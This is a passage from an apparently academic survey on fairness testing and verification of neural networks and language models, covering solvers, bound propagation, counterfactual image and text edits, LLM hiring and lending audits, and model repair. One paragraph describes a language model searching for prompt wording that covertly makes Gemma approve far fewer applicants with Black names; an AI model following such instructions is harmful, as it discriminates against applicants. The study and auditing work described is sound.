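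A network with 100 hidden neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and its dual network has twice as many neurons. Solvers can often rule out a large group of combinations at once, so they do not have to check each one. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out that such problems are NP-hard in general but may still be solvable in practice. One family of solvers has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

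A standard solver performs poorly on its own. Biswas collected 25 networks, most of them from Kaggle, a website where people share machine-learning projects. Given 30 hours for each network, the solver reached an answer for only one.

Fairify makes the problem smaller before the main solver run. It first divides the input space into parts, for example by splitting a long range of values into shorter ones. Within one part, many neurons stay inactive for every input, and Fairify can remove them without changing any label. To find them, it computes the range of values each neuron can take, then runs a quick solver check on neurons whose range doesn't show whether they are always inactive. The solver then has up to 100 seconds to check the reduced network.

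If that fails, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 simulated inputs, also removes neurons that were never active and whose values look small, and gives the solver another 100 seconds. Removing these neurons may change some labels, so any proof applies only to the reduced network. Biswas suggests that the developer deploy the reduced network instead of the original.

With 30 minutes for each network, Fairify determined whether violating pairs existed in 19 of the 25 networks, and all 19 had them. Dividing the input space without removing neurons gave no improvement over the plain solver. Fairify could safely remove an average of 96% of the neurons in one Bank Marketing network, but only 11% in one Census Income network, for which it could not reach a result.

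Fairify checks parts of the input space separately, so its results can also show a developer which parts contain violations. On a Bank Marketing network with 35 neurons, it proved 354 of 510 parts free of violations and found a violating pair in each of the other 156. The German Credit network on which the search had failed had violations in only 2 of 201 parts. On the Census Income networks, Fairify covered less than 5% of the parts in the time allowed.

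### Enclosing the outputs in intervals

Bound propagation calculates a range for every neuron without splitting the network into cases. It starts with a range for each input feature and works layer by layer to the output. If the output range lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, every input within the starting ranges gets the same label.

Ma and colleagues, whose method for repairing networks relies on such ranges, give a small example. The protected input x₁ runs from 0 to 8 and the non-protected input x₂ from −1 to 1. The network computes

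- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)
- y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

and gives the positive label if y is at least 0. The sum inside h₁ is lowest at 0 − 6 = −6 and highest at 8 + 6 = 14, and the same holds for h₂. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so both neurons lie between 0 and 14. The output therefore lies between 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 and 1.

This range is correct but too wide. For y to reach −1.8, both neurons would have to equal 14 at once, but h₁ reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. The calculation treats the neurons as independent although both depend on x₂. Their sum never exceeds 16, so the true range of y is −0.6 to 1.

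In this example the extra width does not affect the verdict, because the network breaks the same-label requirement. With x₂ fixed at 0, changing x₁ from 4 to 8 lowers y from 0.2 to −0.6. But if the constant in the formula for y were 2 instead of 1, the true range would be 0.4 to 2, and everyone would get the positive label. The calculated range would be −0.8 to 2, which includes zero, so it could not rule out a violating pair.

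The proof can still succeed if we split the ranges. When we cut the range of x₂ into four equal parts and repeat the calculation for each, the lowest value of y in any part is 0.1. We can avoid the split by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. Ma and colleagues use the upper bounds 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 for h₁ and 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2 for h₂. When we add these, x₂ cancels out and leaves 1.4x₁ + 8.4, which is at most 19.6. The output is then at least 2 − 1.96 = 0.04, which completes the proof.

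*FairQuant* uses formulas to calculate a separate output range for each protected group, such as women and men, within a part of the input space. If both ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, that part has no violating pairs. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair in it is a violating pair. Otherwise, the tool splits the part in two along the attribute it estimates has the most influence on the output, then repeats the calculation on each new part.

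The paper's example is a hiring network with three inputs: an interview score i from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and a sex code s that is 0 for women and 1 for men. It computes

- h₁ = ReLU(2i + 0.5s + 1.2e)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.2i + 0.7s + 0.4e)
- output = 0.2h₁ − h₂

and accepts the applicant if the output is above zero. There are 30 combinations of interview score and experience, and so 30 pairs to compare. Over the whole input space, the output range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, which settles nothing. FairQuant then separates interview scores of 4 and 5 from the rest. For these applicants the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36, so the network accepts all of them, and the tool has certified 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Another split certifies everyone with an interview score of 3 and brings the total to 60%.

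If we check all 30 pairs by hand, we find 6 violating pairs, all with interview scores of 1 or 2, so the true share without violations is 80%. FairQuant's certified share is always a lower bound on the true share, and further splitting usually brings it closer. A lender could use the certified share to show that at least, for example, 80% of possible inputs are free of violations. Fairify instead reports a network as unfair if any part of the input space contains a violating pair.

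The researchers report that FairQuant often finishes in seconds on networks where Fairify certifies little or nothing in 30 minutes. FairQuant still leaves some inputs undecided. It stops splitting a part of the input space after a set number of cuts, or once random sampling finds a violating pair there.

Libra, an earlier tool, also computes bounds on the network's behaviour, but works backwards from the outputs to the inputs that could produce them. It can certify parts of the input space but cannot produce a violating pair, because its bounds may include inputs that do not get the label. Xie and colleagues compared it with DeepGemini, which splits the input space and calls a solver on each part. On COMPAS networks with 50 to 250 hidden neurons and a limit of 30 minutes, DeepGemini certified an average of 51% of the input space and Libra 27%. Libra spent most of its time on a preliminary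 analysis and could not finish on a network with 150 neurons.

### One applicant's neighbourhood or every applicant

Existing verifiers mostly check robustness to small changes around one input, but the same-label requirement applies to the whole input space. *FairQuant* explains that stretching a robustness verifier to cover that space doesn't work because it would mean trying to prove that all inputs get the same label, which is false for any useful classifier. Running the verifier on two joined copies of the network avoids this problem. When the researchers tried this with α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, it found violating pairs in seconds but didn't measure how much of the input space was fair.

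| Tool | Method | Guarantee | What it can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify | constraint solving on reduced networks | global, part by part | proofs and violating pairs |
| PyFair | constraint solving, path by path | global, if it exhausts every path | a proof or a violating pair |
| Libra | bounds, working backwards | global, part by part | certified share |
| FairQuant | bounds, with repeated splitting | global, part by part | certified, violating and undecided shares |
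| LCIFR | robustness under a chosen distance | local | a certificate for one person |
| FairNNV | the set of all outputs a neighbourhood can produce | local | a certificate for one person |

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested FairNNV on two small Census Income networks. They measured the share of people for whom the tool could certify that the label stayed the same, first when only the protected attribute changed, and then when the other attributes could also vary by a small tolerance, as in the relaxed same-label requirement. They call the first, strict version "counterfactual fairness", although it holds fixed everything that the protected attribute might cause. The table gives the certified share and the average time per person.

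| Hidden neurons | Protected attribute only | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 8, in two layers | 89%, 0.8 s | 69%, 2.2 s | 22%, 5.5 s |
| 50, in one layer | 87%, 0.7 s | 71%, 21.8 s | 27%, 98.7 s |

If the inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1, as is common, a tolerance of 0.10 is a tenth of each attribute's range. That covers a large neighbourhood, and checking the network with 50 neurons took well over a hundred times as long at this tolerance as it did for the strict version.

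A person can go uncertified without being a discriminatory instance. The neighbourhood may contain a real violating pair, or the calculated set of outputs may be too wide, as in the example from Ma and colleagues. Tumlin and colleagues do not separate these possibilities. With a tolerance, even a real violation may not involve discrimination, because a network that ignores sex can still break the relaxed requirement. The fall from 89% to 22% may therefore mostly reflect how many people are close enough to the boundary for changes within the tolerance to cross it.

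A local proof is mainly useful with a tolerance, because without one a tester can often run the network on each protected value instead. In either case, the percentages describe the people whom Tumlin and colleagues tested and are no guarantee for anyone else.

### How often the proofs succeed

*Concolic Testing* used the same 25 networks as Biswas. Its main comparison did not use dual networks. The search took one real input at a time, held the non-protected attributes fixed and used a solver to look for a protected value that would change the label.

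| Dataset | Protected attribute | Networks | Violations found by the single-input search | Violations found by Fairify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | race | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Bank Marketing | age | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| German Credit | sex | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 25 | 23 | 19 |

Together, the two tools found violating pairs in 24 of the 25 networks. The single-input search had the advantage of a longer time limit. Fairify stopped after 30 minutes, while the search took ten hours to find a violation in one Bank Marketing network. But on three of the five networks where only the search succeeded, it took less than 30 minutes, so the extra time does not explain its whole lead.

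Six of the 25 networks had a violation rate of zero when the researchers sampled records from the datasets. At least five of these six have violating pairs. The sixth, a German Credit network with 138 neurons, is the one that neither tool could settle.

PyFair's dual networks allow several protected attributes to change together. PyFair tested 17 networks this way and found violating pairs in 15. It was sometimes faster than the single-input search had been with one attribute. It took 16 seconds instead of 175 on one Census Income network, but more than 11 hours instead of 34 seconds on a German Credit network.

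In all of these successes, PyFair found a violating pair, which a search might also have found. To test whether PyFair could prove a network fair, the researchers took the five German Credit networks and set every weight leaving the age input to zero. PyFair proved only two of the five fair within the 30-minute limit. These were the smallest, with 23 and 24 neurons in the original versions. One took 40 seconds and the other 1,798, two seconds short of the limit. The three that PyFair could not settle had 64, 114 and 138 neurons. The zero weights make it obvious that these networks ignore age, so a network whose fairness is less obvious is likely to be even harder to prove fair.

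A proof is more likely when the question is restricted to a smaller group. Xie and colleagues asked whether COMPAS networks with 40 to 120 hidden neurons treated women under 25 differently by race. DeepGemini settled the question for all 60 networks, in under four minutes on average even for the largest, and proved 26 of them fair within that group. Thirty of the networks were trained on data adjusted to remove bias, and 6 of those still had a violating pair. Biswas calls such restricted questions "targeted fairness". They suit a lender who wants a guarantee for a particular kind of customer, but the guarantee doesn't cover other customers.

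### What a proof covers

A proof applies to the network and the set of inputs given to the verifier. Fairify takes the range of each attribute from the training data, so weekly working hours in Census Income run from 1 to 100. A proof does not cover applicants whom a lender later accepts if their values fall outside the proved ranges or if the rules on valid inputs exclude them.

The verifier also works with a mathematical version of the network. PyFair replaces the final sigmoid with a direct comparison against the threshold, because its solver handles weighted sums but not exponentials. This leaves every label unchanged in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and *Concolic Testing* warns that PyFair's proofs do not automatically cover the effects of rounding.

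Rounding changes one result in the hiring network from *FairQuant*. A woman with an interview score of 1 and no experience has an output of 0.4, so the network accepts her. For a man with the same record, h₁ is 2.5 and h₂ is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which makes the output exactly 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The network refuses him, and the two form a violating pair. But in standard double-precision arithmetic, a computer calculates 0.7 − 0.2 as slightly less than 0.5, so the man's output is just above zero and the network accepts him too. Rounding removes a violation in this case, but it could also create one that a proof had ruled out. Such cases are rare because the output must be extremely close to the threshold, and a tester could guard against them by requiring the verifier to leave a small margin on either side.

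Proving the same-label requirement does not rule out discrimination through proxies, so a lender that practises redlining without using race as an input would pass. The networks with zero weights for age could still favour one age group through job history or savings.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

The verifiers described so far need the network's weights. A lender may refuse to share them, because they are valuable and could reveal information about the people in the training data. An applicant or regulator would then have to trust the lender's claim that a proof exists.

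A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, FairProof, that uses such proofs to certify local fairness. FairProof works only on ReLU networks and goes through every possible combination of active neurons, so its running time grows exponentially with network size. In practice it is limited to networks with about 100 weights.

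Their own system, PANDA, uses bound propagation instead and works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to the weights. This works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the contents and the lender cannot change them later.
2. The lender calculates bounds on the outputs around one applicant in the ordinary way, without cryptography, and commits to every intermediate result.
3. The lender produces a proof that each result follows correctly from the committed weights.
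4. The applicant or regulator checks the proof, which takes seconds.

Checking a bound takes less computation than finding it, so the lender can search for good bounds outside the cryptographic proof and then prove only that they are valid. Zhong and colleagues used this approach to certify image classifiers with 2.9 million weights, about ten thousand times the size that FairProof can handle, in under six minutes each.

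Those image tests concerned robustness to small changes, not fairness. The fairness comparison was a single test on a Census Income network with ten hidden neurons. PANDA produced the proof in 35 seconds, about half the time FairProof took, and checked it in 1.2 seconds. FairProof's proof was smaller and faster to check. The experiments also used simpler versions of the cryptographic methods, and these versions do not hide the weights completely. Zhong and colleagues expect that hiding them completely would slow the proofs by only a small factor.

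PANDA has to convert the weights to whole numbers, so its proof covers a rounded copy of the network. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the rounded bounds differed from the original ones and found that PANDA still certified every case that the ordinary method certified. They do not prove that a certificate for the rounded copy always holds for the original. The lender also has to disclose the number and size of the network's layers, although it could disguise these by adding dummy neurons.

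Each certificate covers one applicant's neighbourhood, so a lender would have to produce a new one for every customer who asked. The customer would also need evidence that the lender had made the decision with the committed network, since a lender could commit to a fair network and run a different one.

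## Images, text and language models

The searches and proofs described so far all change a number in the column that records the protected attribute, but photographs and text have no such column. A photograph shows sex and race through thousands of pixels that also convey age, expression and lighting, and a CV may reveal them through a first name, a pronoun or membership of a club. To apply the same-label requirement to such inputs, the tester has to create a second version of each one in which only the protected attribute differs.

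An image classifier C can be tested on an input x and an altered version T(x), such as a photograph of a man and the same photograph edited to make him look like a woman. The two form a violating pair if C(x) ≠ C(T(x)). *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines individual fairness for image classifiers this way, and requires T to change the protected attribute while preserving all other information. No editing program is certain to do that. If T also makes the person look ten years older, the label may have changed because of age. The tester therefore needs evidence that the edit changed the apparent attribute and nothing else. This practical problem remains even if one accepts that race can, in principle, change on its own.

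### Altering a face

DeepFAIT, the tool presented in that paper, alters faces with CycleGAN, a variant of the generative adversarial networks described earlier. One generator turns pictures of men into pictures of women, for example, and another does the reverse. Training pursues three goals at once:

1. The output should look like a real photograph from the target group.
2. The output should stay close to the original, pixel by pixel.
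3. Running the output through the reverse generator should give back the original picture.

The last two goals limit unintended changes but don't prevent them. If the women in the training photographs have longer hair and wear more make-up than the men, adding both to a man's picture makes it look more like the target group. The reverse generator can learn to remove them, so the third goal does little to discourage the change. The developers did match the photographs by sex when they trained the generators for race, and by race when they trained those for sex.

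DeepFAIT can also search for violations using gradients, much as ADF does. It adds the same small change to both pictures in a pair, so they still differ only in the original edit. To measure how often a network fails, it uses existing photographs, because random pixels almost never form a meaningful image.

The researchers made 40 variants of a face-recognition network by altering its weights or neurons. Changing a person's apparent sex changed the label for between 11% and 36% of test photographs, depending on the variant. These rates are hard to interpret because the network's task is to recognise which of 2,622 celebrities a photograph shows. An edit that makes a famous man look like a woman may also make him look like somebody else, in which case a different name is a reasonable answer. The test suits their other network better because that network estimates age, and changing someone's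 apparent sex should not change the estimate as long as the generator does not alter apparent age.

Zheng and colleagues extended NeuronFair to images by training a separate classifier to label faces as male or female, then adjusting the pixels until that label flips. The changes can be so slight that a man in an edited image still looks like a man to people. If the network under test also changes its label, it may be responding to the pixel changes rather than to sex.

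### Checking the edited picture

Newer editing programs give the tester more control. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) criticises earlier methods for producing poor images or changing attributes that should have stayed fixed. It edits photographs according to written instructions using a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. It then filters the edited images and checks their reliability.

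In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. They used Google's Gemini image model to produce ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two sexes. Their instructions were to change only the face and to preserve features including the background, clothing, pose, expression and approximate age. They checked that the edits stayed mostly within the face and that the intended race and sex were visible. Of the 480 images, 97.9% passed the second check.

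Some of the remaining problems come from changing only the face. A woman's face on a man's body can look wrong, so the researchers also checked whether such mismatches, or small changes of expression, could explain their results. The instructions allowed minor changes to hair or accessories if the picture would otherwise look implausible. These changes spoil the comparison only if the tester regards hairstyle as a separate attribute rather than as part of looking female.

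Automatic checks can help, but no single one is enough. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), which is about explaining image classifiers, not fairness, separately measures whether the intended change appeared, whether a face-recognition network still matches the person, and whether a face detector still finds a face, among other things. One editing method produced the intended change in 99.8% of cases and preserved identity in 95.1%, but the detector failed to find a face in its pictures much more often than in those of a rival method. A tester could also use the editing method to replace one man's features with another man's. If the label changes about as often as it does when sex changes, the editing itself is probably responsible.

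Chen and colleagues used their pictures to test five models that accept both images and text. They showed each model two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which person earned more. Each question used 2,160 pairs, each shown in both orders. They kept a result only if the model chose the same person both times, and discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach.

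These questions did not allow "no difference" as an answer, so the results show which answer a model tends to give when it has to choose, but not how often it would label two versions of a photograph differently if given them separately. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to place one person at a time in a salary band, which is closer to the same-label test.

### Swapping words

In text, the simplest edit replaces one identity term with another, such as "African" with "Latino" or "she" with "he". ADF, the gradient search from Zhang and colleagues, has a version that combines such swaps with changes to the surrounding words. One of its test cases is a classifier that labels comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or not. The search works as follows:

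1. Find the identity words in the comment by using a prepared list, and try every alternative. For country alone, the list has 160 values.
2. If no swap changes the label, keep the one that changes the output most. In the published example, this replaces "African" with "Latino".
3. Find the non-protected word whose gradient differs most between the two versions. Here it is "Jews".
4. In both versions, replace that word with one of its ten closest matches in a dictionary, choosing the one that best fits the direction of the gradient. Then return to step 1.

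A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a slightly changed list usually matches no word, so the search has to choose replacement words from a dictionary. On average, the gradient method found 2.68 times as many discriminatory instances as random word replacement.

In the example, the dictionary's suggestions for "Jews" included "Nazis", and the search replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies". The new comment violated the requirement, since changing "African" in it changed the label. But the search had treated "Jews" as a non-protected word although the protected attribute was ethnicity, and the replacement had changed the original comment's meaning. Like a record of a female husband in the Census Income data, such a comment proves that the classifier can fail, but not that it fails on realistic inputs.

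Swapping even one word can make a sentence false or odd. A true statement about violence against one ethnic group may become a false accusation when the group changes, and a toxicity classifier could reasonably treat the two differently. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about giving birth produces a description few readers would expect. Swapping pronouns can also cause grammatical errors, since "her" becomes "him" when it is an object and "his" when it is a possessive.

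Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, had 18 language models judge customer-service workers from 3,000 call transcripts. To vary a worker's apparent ethnicity, they changed only the name in some transcripts and added cues, such as a few words of Spanish, in others. Added words signal ethnicity more strongly but also alter what the worker said, so the researchers had another language model compare each altered transcript with the original. If the meaning had changed, they discarded the new version and tried again, up to three times.

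Such a check is only as reliable as the model that performs it. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite consumer complaints in different styles without changing the facts. Two other models then checked for factual changes that could affect the outcome, and one found them in 3.3% of rewrites while the other found them in 11.7%. Rewriting a whole complaint is more likely to change the facts than swapping a name, but the disagreement shows that a single automated checker can miss many such changes or report many that aren't there.

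### What a name carries

Studies of hiring and lending usually change only the applicant's name, which avoids most problems of grammar and meaning. But besides race or sex, a name can suggest a wealthier family or a foreign background, and it can suggest age because names go in and out of fashion. Some names also appear far more often than others in a language model's training data, which may affect its output.

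A single pair of names cannot show that race caused a difference, because each name has its own quirks. Testers use lists of names so that these quirks are more likely to average out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from lists based on voter registration and mortgage data. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group, the minimum needed to separate the effect of one name from that of the group. A longer list does not remove the effect of social class if most of the names for one group also suggest a lower class.

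Swapping names within a group is a useful control. If replacing one typically white name with another changes the label as often as replacing it with a typically Black name does, the changes are not evidence of racial discrimination. They still show that a person's name can affect the decision.

Removing the name does not give a neutral standard. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to otherwise identical CVs without them. A Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the CV had a name. This held for both male and female names, and for names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. A Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher when the CV had a name, whether male or female.

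### Language models as recruiters and lenders

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to invite applicants to a telephone interview. They wrote fictitious profiles for about 6,000 real job advertisements and gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically white or typically Black. The model received one profile at a time and output "yes" or "no". The table shows five of the models.

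| Model | Gap in callback rates | Only the white name called back | Only the Black name called back | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 points in favour of Black names | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points in favour of Black names | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.16 points, not significant | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
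| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 points, not significant | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by a margin that could be due to chance given how many models were tested, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training to make models behave well reversed the earlier bias.

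A preference for women also appears outside the United States. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used five models to compare 2,976 pairs of applications in a Japanese setting. Applications with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, at 0.38 standard deviations of the within-pair difference, and was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically white or Black. The approval rates were almost the same, at 27.27% for applications with white names and 27.13% for those with Black names. The model gave different answers for 22 pairs, approving only the application with the white name in 12 and only the one with the Black name in 10.

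That result applies only to the instructions they used. They then used another language model to search for instructions that would make Gemma treat the two groups differently without openly asking for discrimination. The most effective instructions told Gemma to consider whether the applicant's overall presentation, including the name, suggested social credibility. With these instructions, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with white names and 10.0% with Black names on 500 new pairs. A lender would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its instructions.

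*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a broader study, contradicts some of the hiring results. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models either rated applicants, gave a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and at most 0.5 points within the margin of error.

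The two hiring studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated applicants from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, and Gao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in most later models. The yes-or-no results are harder to reconcile, because one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran report a smaller gap averaged over all five of their models. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each field. If most of those were clear acceptances or clear rejections, changing the name would rarely have changed the decision.

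The wording and form of the request also affect the result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked one model to write about people of different sexes and religions. Stereotyped keywords appeared in more than 5% of outputs for every group when the model was asked to continue a story, but in less than 5% for every group when it was asked to write a personnel memo. A tester who used only one of these tasks could therefore have reported that the model stereotyped every group or none.

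Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applicants who were identical except for names from different racial groups, and the models always ranked them as equal. They did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the models were asked in an open question what such a request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a fairness or bias test. A tie in such an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model would rank a realistic shortlist.

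The researchers therefore also hid the comparison by varying the applicants' quality, while keeping applications equally strong overall across racial groups. They found no significant racial effect. Applicants listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the effect of being listed first was larger.

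### When the model disagrees with itself

A language model usually chooses each word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. If it approves an application with probability 0.7, two identical requests can produce different answers. So if the label changes after a name swap, the name may not be the cause. For a random classifier, the same-label requirement naturally becomes a requirement that both versions of an applicant have the same probability of receiving each label.

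The tester needs to know how often the label changes when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this for a language model that makes medical decisions. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The answers differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so testers need a separate baseline for each model and decision.

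To see how to use such a baseline, suppose a language model approves a loan in 80% of runs when the application describes the applicant as green, and in 60% when the same application describes the applicant as purple.

| Two runs to compare | Chance of different labels |
|---|---|
| green and green | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |
| purple and purple | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% |
| green and purple | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% |

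The flip rate after a change of race is 44%, only 4 points above the average of the two baselines, which is 40%. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this holds in general. If a and b are the two approval probabilities, then

expected flip rate = average of the two identical-prompt rates + (a − b)².

In the example, (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, so a large difference in treatment adds little to the flip rate. A tester who measured the baseline only for purple applicants would find fewer flips when race changed (44%) than when the prompt stayed the same (48%), and might wrongly conclude that race had no effect.

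Comparing how often each label appears is more informative. If the tester runs each version 100 times and gets 80 approvals for green and 60 for purple, the difference is 20 points with a margin of error of about 12, so race almost certainly matters. With only ten runs of each, the margin would be about 39 points, and a 20-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Testing many applicants once each takes less computation than testing each one repeatedly. Among 1,000 applicants with these same probabilities, we would expect 320 pairs in which only the green version gets the loan and 120 in which only the purple version does, an imbalance that reveals the bias. But if the model favoured the green version of half the applicants and the purple version of the other half by the same amount, we would expect about 220 pairs in each direction, and the counts would not show the bias. Finding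 it would require repeated runs for individual applicants.

Testers often try to remove randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable word. In experiments by Bellibatlu and colleagues, this eliminated inconsistent answers for three of the four models they ran on their own computer. A model they accessed through an online service still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Small rounding differences can arise when a server processes different groups of requests together, and these can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

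A majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in their main model. The test then applies to the voting system, so it is useful only if the lender or hospital also uses a five-run vote in practice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* instead gives both versions of a patient the same random seed, which determines the random choices, and reports the remaining noise beside its results.

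### Small gaps and frequent flips

Small average gaps can hide frequent changes in individual decisions. In the hiring study, GPT-oss-120b called back applicants with white and Black names at almost the same rate, yet gave different answers for 11.7% of pairs. It called back only 13% of applicants, so among pairs with at least one callback, roughly three fifths had only one. Gemma-4-31B had a larger racial gap but gave different answers for only 2.3% of pairs.

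Most of these differences may not be due to race. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated each answer as fixed, but the online services they used can still give different answers to the same prompt. Other differences may come from individual names, or from racial preferences that favour Black applicants for some jobs and white applicants for others. Repeating identical prompts would measure the randomness, and swapping names within each race would measure the effect of individual names.

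Priest's study of complaints included more of these controls. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest people of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. The same two models and a third system then decided whether the customer should receive money. Writing style is a proxy rather than a protected attribute, so a changed decision does not violate the strict same-label requirement. However, the study does separate average gaps from individual changes.

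On 1,000 new complaints, the styles associated with older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but the gap in how often customers received money never exceeded half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint still received different decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Decisions also varied among rewrites in which neither checking model had found a significant factual change.

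Priest could estimate the sources of variation for the one system that reported probabilities. Style differences that held across rewriting models accounted for only 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the rewriting model, the exact wording, the order of the answer options and randomness. The instability was therefore mostly arbitrary rather than a consistent preference for one social group, but a customer could still lose compensation because of how they phrased a complaint.

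## Repairing a model that fails the test

A developer who finds violating pairs can eliminate all of them by removing the protected attribute from the model's inputs or by averaging the model's outputs over every value the attribute can take. More complex repairs change the network itself and usually leave some violations, so they are worth using only if they have some other advantage.

### Removing the attribute or averaging over it

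A developer can remove a protected attribute by retraining the model without that column, or by keeping the model and setting every weight leaving that input to zero. Either way, changing only that attribute no longer changes the label for any input. Setting the weights to zero is equivalent to coding everyone's attribute as 0, which is an arbitrary choice. Retraining avoids that choice, but the new model can rely more on proxies, the remaining features that correlate with the attribute.

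Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, keep the trained model and average its scores. With two protected values, the new score is

new score = ½ × (score with code 0 + score with code 1).

Both versions of an applicant go through the same calculation, so they get the same score and label. This works only if each protected value has the same weight for every applicant. If the lender gave an applicant's actual value a weight of 70% and the other value 30%, the score would still depend on the actual value.

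Averaging moves each score by half the difference between the two versions, so applicants whose score didn't depend on the attribute keep their old score. For the lender whose score adds 0.3 for applicants coded 1, those coded 0 gain 0.15 and those coded 1 lose 0.15. Applicants with $10,000 of debt used to need an income of $47,500 if they were coded 1 and $55,000 if they were coded 0. Now both groups need $51,250.

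Arévalo and Oliva tried this on logistic regression and two kinds of decision-tree model, using the Census Income, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.4 percentage points to a loss of 0.6. None of the models was a neural network, but the method needs only a model's outputs.

It also narrowed the gap in approval rates between groups in all nine cases, by between 5% and 53%. For logistic regression on Census Income, the gap between men and women fell from 18.7 points to 11.6. For one of the tree models on the same data, it fell only from 19.3 to 18.4. The average gap in true and false positive rates also shrank every time. The remaining gaps come from non-protected attributes that differ between the groups.

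The equalised-odds adjustment from Hardt and colleagues, applied to the same models for comparison, brought the average gap in error rates between groups close to zero but lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points. It also treats the groups differently, so it can give different labels to two people who differ only in protected attributes.

Repairing violating pairs can widen a gap between groups. If the lender that set a separate threshold for each group to equalise their error rates went back to a single threshold, no violating pairs would remain, but the gap in error rates would return.

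Averaging has practical drawbacks too. The model must run once for each combination of protected values, which would mean 90 runs for the Census Income network that Akash and colleagues studied. Some of those combinations describe unrealistic people. A married man's new score, for example, depends partly on the model's score for a female "husband".

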